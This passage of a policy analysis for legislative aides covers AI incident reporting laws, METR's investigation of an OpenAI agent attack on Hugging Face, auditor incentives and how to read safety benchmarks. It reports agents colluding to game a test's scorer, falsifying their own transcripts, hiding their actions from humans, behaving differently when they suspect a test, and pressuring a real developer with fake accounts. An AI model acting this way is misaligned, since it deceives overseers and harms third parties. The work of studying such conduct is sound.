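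OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as warning that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His warning applies much more to monitoring, which OpenAI says has required substantial engineering work and computing power, than to filling in a form. Lawmakers could require reports from all developers but monitoring only from large ones.

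The wider test also has a weakness, because a company would have to judge what was "unexpected", and staff who had seen agents misbehave for months might no longer be surprised. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to refine the rules as experience grows. The agency could use that power to turn their general test into a list of plain triggers, like aviation's.

Arnold and Llerena also see a danger in making companies report only what they find, because a company could avoid reports by looking less carefully. They therefore want minimum standards for risk assessments. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor would also help. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, with names removed where appropriate.

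OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53 appears to have remained unchanged. The governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). By then, Newsom had ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

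On 27 October, Bauer-Kahan's committee held an oversight hearing on SB 53. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. New York may be able to act sooner because its new AI office can make regulations without another law.

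## Whether an inspector admitted by the developer can be believed

In California's view, OpenAI did not have to report the July attack. Much of what the public knows about it therefore comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and three outside researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices, though no law required it to. The researchers published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

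### The terms of the visit

Two of the researchers worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI had asked for one of these, which was whether the hacking test itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was useful, but it also moved some of the blame from OpenAI to the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

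METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits, worth about $400,000, to run the AI models that analyzed the records. Such credits are a weak incentive to favor the developer, since the researchers spent them on the investigation, but the researchers could not have got through the material without them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of its scope and terms. It sent back comments, redactions or edits four times between 2 and 24 August. The agreement also ruled out any judgement on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well the company investigated it and whether its planned remedies would help.

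These terms were looser than some METR had accepted before. METR (2025) disclosed that it had reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. In 2026, OpenAI could cut facts from the report but had agreed in advance that METR could describe the terms of the investigation. That description helps an aide, who can judge the terms much more easily than the technical findings.

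### What the researchers added

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions" but did not mention that agents had worked together. The company itself disclosed their cooperation at a security conference on 5 August, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

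The researchers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The researchers' most important correction was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those before the attack.

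### How the researchers got better evidence

The researchers learned some of this only because they kept questioning their evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set, but said it could work with the existing one if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to keep the existing set because assembling the rest would have taken much longer.

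On the second visit, the researchers took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the transcripts for only three of those. They wrote in their draft that they probably had transcripts for a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the researchers back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them.

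If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The researchers did not discover until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

METR could not force OpenAI to hand over the missing records, but it could tell the public that they were missing, which gave OpenAI a reason to supply them. An inspector with no legal powers who is also forbidden to describe gaps in the evidence has very little leverage over the developer.

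### What the researchers could not address

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report revealed that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs before the breach. The METR team had not seen the report in advance, and the terms it worked under did not allow it to confirm the report's claims. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word for what its staff had known and done.

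OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, "to validate key findings". By Goldman's reasoning about agreement between experts, this gives a legislative aide little extra reason to believe the findings until the aide knows which ones CrowdStrike examined and what evidence it saw.

An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to open a security investigation and pause a number of tests. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and four days later the agents attacked Hugging Face. A lay overseer would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had been told. Neither question requires technical knowledge, but the seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on did not cover them.

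Senator Josh Hawley later tried to fill this gap by letter. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with a deadline of 1 October. He had to ask the company for facts that an inspector with a broader remit could have found in its files.

The researchers also could not question or test the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to read them. They warned that it made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. Figures such as the 700 attackers are therefore estimates, and an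 aide who quotes them should say "about".

### The critics and METR's answers

METR itself disclosed a reason to question its independence. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

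Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". Arnold and Llerena objected to the whole arrangement. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as writing that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence.

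METR listed these limits in its own report. It also praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions during a busy period, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. That judgement is fair for access to records of what the models did, but the exercise is a poor precedent for finding out what a company did.

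Another objection is that a report is not independent if its subject can cut material from it. METR addresses this by stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers also explained many of the cuts. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. An aide cannot verify the first-page statement, but a committee could ask each researcher to repeat it under oath.

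METR depends on developers mostly for access, so money is probably not the main source of pressure on it. In August it announced that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. When it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol that month, it had already worked with OpenAI and had published an evaluation of the same model in June.

The August report does not seem to have ended METR's relationship with OpenAI. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One case is not enough to tell whether OpenAI tolerates criticism well or METR kept its criticism mild enough to be tolerated.

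### A trial that changed the auditors' terms

Much better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they examine no longer choose and pay them.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements themselves would cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking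 them all.

The trial covered 473 plants for two years. Half of them, which the researchers picked at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- **A common fund.** Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
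- **Repeat measurements.** An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than very low readings. The four changes cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

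Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take a plant from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new terms. An aide deciding whether to trust an audit may therefore learn more from the auditor's contract than from the auditor's reputation.

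Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What carries over to AI

An auditor hired by an AI developer has the same conflict of interest as the auditors hired by plants in Gujarat. Those auditors had a motive for leniency even without result-based fees, because a plant could hire someone else the next year. An AI developer could do that too, so the Illinois ban on such fees does not remove the conflict.

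A legislature could copy random assignment and the common fund fairly easily. The state would keep a list of qualified auditors, draw one at random for each developer and pay the fees from a levy on all developers. The obstacle is the shortage of auditors. If only two or three firms are competent and one already sells services to the developer, only one or two remain for the draw.

Repeat measurement is harder to copy for AI. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney two weeks later and get a comparable reading. An AI test can sometimes be just as repeatable, if the developer keeps the exact version of the model and the second tester uses the same settings. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat a test on the locked-away model behind most of the July attack. And no instrument can measure whether "the safeguards are adequate", so two careful experts could examine the same evidence and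 honestly disagree.

There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat. The chance of at least one repeat would be

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An AI auditor with a single client writes one report a year. If the state repeated one audit in five, a false report would have an 80% chance of going undetected.

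Re-checking a sample of statements from every audit would work better than repeating a few whole audits. Suppose an auditor's report contains 200 factual statements about a company's records, such as "staff ran this test on 3 May", and 10% of them are false. If a second team traced 20 randomly chosen statements to the original logs, it would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one false statement. The METR researchers similarly traced 100 random messages and learned how much evidence they were missing. This method works for checking records, but it cannot settle whether a model is safe.

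### Five questions about any audit

The Gujarat trial shows why an overseer should ask who chose the examiner, who paid, and whether anyone re-checked the work. The METR investigation adds two more questions: what the terms excluded, and who could edit the report. An aide can answer all five questions from a contract, a statute or the opening pages of a report, without understanding any of the tests.

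| Question | Gujarat, after the changes | METR at OpenAI | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner? | A random draw | OpenAI | The developer |
| Who paid? | A common fund, at a flat rate | No fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in computing credits | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| What did the terms exclude? | Matters outside the state's standard audit | The company's conduct, safeguards and remedies; events before 26 June or after 13 July | Whether the safety framework is good enough; whether the developer filed its incident notices |
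| Who could edit the report? | Auditors reported to the regulator as well as the plant | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The developer redacts the copy that the public and state officials receive |
| Did anyone re-check? | Yes, an independent agency, with a 20% chance for each reading | OpenAI repeated one test of completeness; no outsider had that role | The act does not require it |

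The Illinois audit resembles Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one in how the auditor is chosen and whether anyone re-checks the auditor's work. But it has some advantages over the METR investigation. The developer cannot refuse an audit, withhold necessary records or limit the auditor to 18 days of its choosing, and the auditor examines the company's conduct, which METR could not do.

Poor answers to the five questions weaken a favourable opinion much more than an unfavourable one, so the report can still be useful. Suppose half of all developers follow their frameworks, and a lenient auditor gives a favourable opinion to 95% of those that do and 80% of those that don't. A favourable opinion then raises an aide's confidence that a developer complies from 50% to only 54%. An unfavourable one lowers it to 20%, because even a lenient auditor seldom fails a developer that complies.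 If better terms cut false passes by 80%, as in Gujarat, only 16% of non-compliant developers would pass, and a favourable opinion would raise the aide's confidence to 86%.

By the same reasoning, an aide can give considerable weight to the METR report's finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, since OpenAI had strong reason to challenge it and the researchers published it anyway. The report's lack of criticism of OpenAI's managers deserves no weight, because the researchers had agreed not to examine them.

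A committee can also ask the examiner the five questions. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. A senator with no technical training could ask him which requests for data OpenAI had refused, and whether the researchers had softened any finding to protect their access.

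## Whether safety test results tell a lay reader anything

An aide who knows who chose an examiner, who paid and what the terms excluded still has to work out what the figures mean. Many figures in transparency reports are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give to a model. The people who ran the test made at least five choices that could have changed a score such as "59% on a virology test."

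### How testers arrive at a figure

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software flaws, but 39.0% on a new version that used flaws from the previous three months. If several models get full marks on a test, their scores can't show which is the most dangerous. An aide who sees a score of 100% should ask whether a harder test exists.

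Testers also choose which version of a model to test, because developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they train it. An earlier checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint is more capable. If the two were equally capable and the nine successes fell between them at random, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved an industrial simulation that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of progress.

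The result also depends on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, a process specialists call elicitation. Testers can give the model better instructions, more tools or more attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten, it will probably fail in a single attempt but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A low score therefore shows the least a model can do, and more thorough testing might raise the score.

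Testers run a model with its safeguards off to learn what it is capable of, which matters if someone steals its weights or gets around its safeguards, and with them on to learn what an ordinary user could get from it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a share of requests, and a determined user can make many. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

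Finally, the developer compares the result with a threshold, if it has set one. Anthropic asked teams to work on a biology task with its Mythos 5.2 model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Developers can change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds since the previous edition, including the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

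### Two honest verdicts on one model

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example in which the answer format changed the result. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked its o3 model to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later asked o3 and an earlier model, o1, to pick every correct answer, which is much harder.

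Suppose a developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards whenever a new model scores at least five percentage points higher than the previous one. This example uses real scores but an invented promise.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 | Gain | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 0 points | Nothing |
| Pick every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 9 points | Stronger safeguards |

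OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so nobody cheated. Both models may have reached the highest score that the easier format allowed, which would have hidden the newer model's improvement. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions.

A lay reader could misread the harder test too, because 44% looks like a failing grade. The test's creators found that expert virologists averaged about 22%, so both models did better than the average expert.

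Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The researchers disclosed a flaw in this comparison, which is that the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model.

### When a model recognises a test

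An accurate result can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

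A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases where the suspicion affected a choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

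The effect could be large. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If it breaks the rules in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not, testers will measure a rule-breaking rate of about 0.6%, while customers will experience about 4.5%.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, given internet access for a UK institute's hacking exercise, went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

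Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

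Bad behaviour in a test therefore deserves more weight than good behaviour. Newer models did better in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An aide could not settle that dispute, but could ask whether a developer has measured how its model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

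### What a second tester can confirm

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, seemed to point the other way. It reported that the model succeeded in all of Irregular's network attack simulations but not against "fully hardened targets".

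UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute concluded that these results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

Irregular and the institute may both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. An aide could ask each of them what defences its targets had and whether anyone was watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending Zero Energy and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

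GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, but it doesn't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

By Goldman's reasoning, the institute's agreement with OpenAI is meaningful evidence, because the institute built its own network and ran its own test. But it ran that test with the safeguards off, so it confirmed only what the model can do. The test cannot support the claim that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, which is about its safeguards.

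A second tester also needs enough access to find a problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. It proposes standard levels so that companies and testers can describe access consistently. These levels would help an aide distinguish a week of testing the public version from two months of testing an unrestricted one.

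### One test for every company

Developers often choose different tests, or different versions of the same test, so their reports are hard to compare. Gray Swan avoids this problem by running its own tests on many companies' models. Its tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models.

One benchmark, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

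GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An aide can use that comparison without understanding how the scenarios work, because both models faced the same ones and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, may be due to chance. The exact model name also matters, because Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%.

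A ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at the same rate in real use, a company that gave it 10,000 tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating a day. The aide should also read Gray Swan's independence policy to find out whether Gray Swan does other paid work for the companies it ranks.

### What a reporting template adds

A reporting template can make missing information easy to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things a developer should report about benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. They include the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the number of runs, a human comparison and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

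In one of the standard's sample answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would require further testing. An aide could compare that statement with the published score in a minute.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, seven went unmet in all three reports. All three lacked a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what would have proved the conclusion wrong. For any single test, Google's report at least partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, OpenAI's at most 11 of 20, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

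All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these scores do not show that the companies ignored an agreed standard. The graders had helped write STREAM, and acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They chose companies that were among the most open about such tests, so reports from other developers were probably weaker.

McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a developer could meet every criterion while reporting a badly flawed evaluation. STREAM also lets developers withhold dangerous details if an independent party has seen them and vouches for them in the report. For those details, the aide again has to decide whether to trust an outside party's word.

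### Training to the test

Any simple score gives companies a reason to improve the score itself, which made xAI's narrow pass on its honesty test hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model on general benchmarks and tuned them to do well, and warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

Even without tuning, a company could benefit from luck. Suppose it has ten equally capable variants of a model, each of which would answer 50% of dangerous questions correctly in the long run. If it gives each variant a separate 100-question test, the lowest score will typically be about 42%. By publishing only that score, the company could make the model appear safely below a danger threshold of 45%.

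Some training to the test is desirable. Training a model to refuse a wide range of requests for help with weapons should improve both its score and its safety. Training to the test becomes a problem when the model learns to handle the test's questions and little else.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. The newer version of ExploitBench used recent flaws, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. However, outsiders cannot judge whether private questions are sensible. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with dangerous details removed, which carries much less risk than releasing the whole test.

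The objection is strongest against a law that sets a pass mark on one named test, because companies would have years to prepare for it. A legislature could instead fund a tester to write new questions each year and publish a few old ones, so that an aide could see what the score measured.

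## Whether the reports reach lawmakers, and whether they can use them

Benchmark scores are public, but state agencies receive incident notices in confidence, along with large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Legislators could learn a lot about unreleased models from these filings, but most of the detail in the notices doesn't reach them, and they may never receive the risk summaries.

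### Following two filings

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that an unreleased model has faked its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to outside computers. The company accepts that this is a critical safety incident and files a notice with the Office of Emergency Services. That month it also sends the office its quarterly risk summary, which mentions two milder cases from January.

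According to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53, the office or the attorney general may send the notice to the Legislature but does not have to. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the company's cybersecurity. The notice is exempt from public-records requests, so a journalist cannot get it that way. Legislators who do not receive it must wait for the annual report, which combines incidents and leaves out names. The episode might appear there as "one incident, involving deception during internal use".

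Legislators will probably not see the risk summary, because the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets officials pass on incident notices and employees' reports of wrongdoing, but has no such provision for risk summaries, and the annual report covers only incidents. Legislators could therefore read about the March incident without learning about the warnings in January. The law does not expressly forbid sharing a risk summary, so a committee could request or subpoena it, but the office might refuse, arguing that legislators are not its staff.

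The gap affects other agencies too. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that states limit the sharing of these assessments, which they think may be the most likely source of information about national security. Federal specialists could do more with a worrying summary than a state emergency office could.

Developers can also leave information out before they file anything. A developer that redacts a published document must describe the redaction, but one that condenses a 60-page assessment into two pages does not have to explain what it omitted.

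| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an incident notice | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Can the public request either filing? | No | No | No |
| How officials treat security and trade-secret risks when passing on notices | Must strongly consider them | May consider them | Must strongly consider them |
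| Annual reports | Beginning 1 January 2027 | Beginning 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| What an annual report covers | Combined, anonymised incidents | The same, plus other relevant safety information and suggested changes to the law | Same as New York |

The New York entries are based on IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Officials in New York and Illinois could choose to include a general lesson from the risk summaries in the wider reports to legislators.

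The Illinois General Assembly also left risk summaries off the list of documents that officials may send to legislators. Its act appears to contain a drafting error, since it exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Until legislators correct this, employees cannot safely rely on the exemption.

### What a committee can learn from a count

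Suppose California's first annual report states that the office reviewed three critical safety incidents. A committee could conclude that someone is using the reporting system and that the office found events serious enough to count. It could not tell whether one company or three were involved, or whether the notices arrived on time. Without company names, an aide also could not compare an incident with what the company was telling the public that month.

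Trends would also be hard to interpret. If the count rose from three to six the next year, models might have become more dangerous, companies might have become better at noticing incidents, or the rise might be due to chance. If nine incidents fell at random across two equally risky years, the second year would have six or more of them about 25% of the time.

Making reports anonymous removes more information here than in most industries because so few companies are involved. Anyone who read that hundreds of agents had attacked a platform for AI models would know the company was OpenAI. To keep companies anonymous, officials may have to remove almost everything a committee could use. They could still publish the number of incidents in each legal category and the number of days each company took to report, without naming anyone.

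Even the due date of California's report is unclear. The law requires it "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean on that day or at some point in the year. Illinois requires its report "by" 1 January, so an aide there can tell on 2 January whether it is late.

Congress gets even less information about the federal testing framework. The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about it in November 2026. The state laws require a yearly count, but no comparable federal statute requires officials to tell Congress how many models they have tested or what they found. A congressional committee could subpoena the records, but that normally requires the majority party's support.

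### Two positions for SB 53

According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53. The office has 1,914 positions. The governor also proposed three positions and $668,000 for a new law on evacuating pets. Legislators had amended SB 53 so late that their estimate of its cost did not include this office. The governor's revised proposals in May added nothing for SB 53, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Hearing Agenda* (2026).

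If five large developers each sent a risk summary every three months, the office would get 20 a year. Two people may be enough to read those closely, but they could not check whether the summaries were right. The whole $618,000 would pay for about one of the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, says California's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Verifying those claims would take far more money and a power to inspect.

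New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026. Illinois has a better way to pay for staff. Its agency must charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it would not have to compete with other programs, such as pet evacuation, for money from the general budget. If the agency hired ten specialists at $300,000 each and six developers registered, each developer would pay $500,000 a year.

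### Who reads for the legislature

In June 2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Agenda* (2026) listed three consultants and a secretary. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Agenda* (2026) listed a staff director, one consultant and an assistant. None of them had a technical job title, though some may have technical training. AI developers are only part of their work, and the same Assembly agenda included a bill on toys with companion chatbots.

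A shortage of time can do as much harm as a shortage of expertise. Before the 10 August hearing on AI and cybersecurity, members received the California State Assembly's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). In its summary of SB 53, staff wrote that developers must report incidents resulting in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. They mistakenly left out deception, the only category that could have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though including it required no technical training.

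At the hearing, Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained that legislators "are being informed post incident". According to CalMatters' transcript, his colleague Jacqui Irwin said members kept up by attending a national committee of state legislators and inviting company representatives to brief them, and that they could also ask the Office of Emergency Services for a briefing. Legislators therefore get much of their information about developers from the companies themselves.

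Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. When it closed, the office had about 140 staff and a budget of about $22 million. Its studies were thorough but often took more than a year, too long to help an aide who needed an answer within days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, now does part of that work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, grew to more than 100 people within a few years. The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so it could examine how the government tests AI models, but it has no general right to a private company's files.

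The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is a closer model for a state. Since 1989 it has given members of both houses briefings, typically four pages long, which outside experts review before publication. It does not test products or inspect companies. A similar unit in Sacramento with five specialists, at $300,000 each, would cost about $1.5 million a year. Its staff could explain a test score, or notice that a background paper had left out a legal category. California already has a fellowship that places scientists with doctorates in legislative offices, but it lasts only a year, so they leave just as they have learned the job.

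### Why the committee chair could not tell

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that no company met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, then added, "Unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. The transcript suggests that she meant the thresholds for being covered by the law, since she went on to call the definition of an incident a "secondary problem".

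"Complying" could mean several things, and each would have needed different evidence.

| What the chair might have wanted to know | What would have settled it | Who had it in August |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law covers a company | A register of covered developers | Only the companies knew for certain; California has no register |
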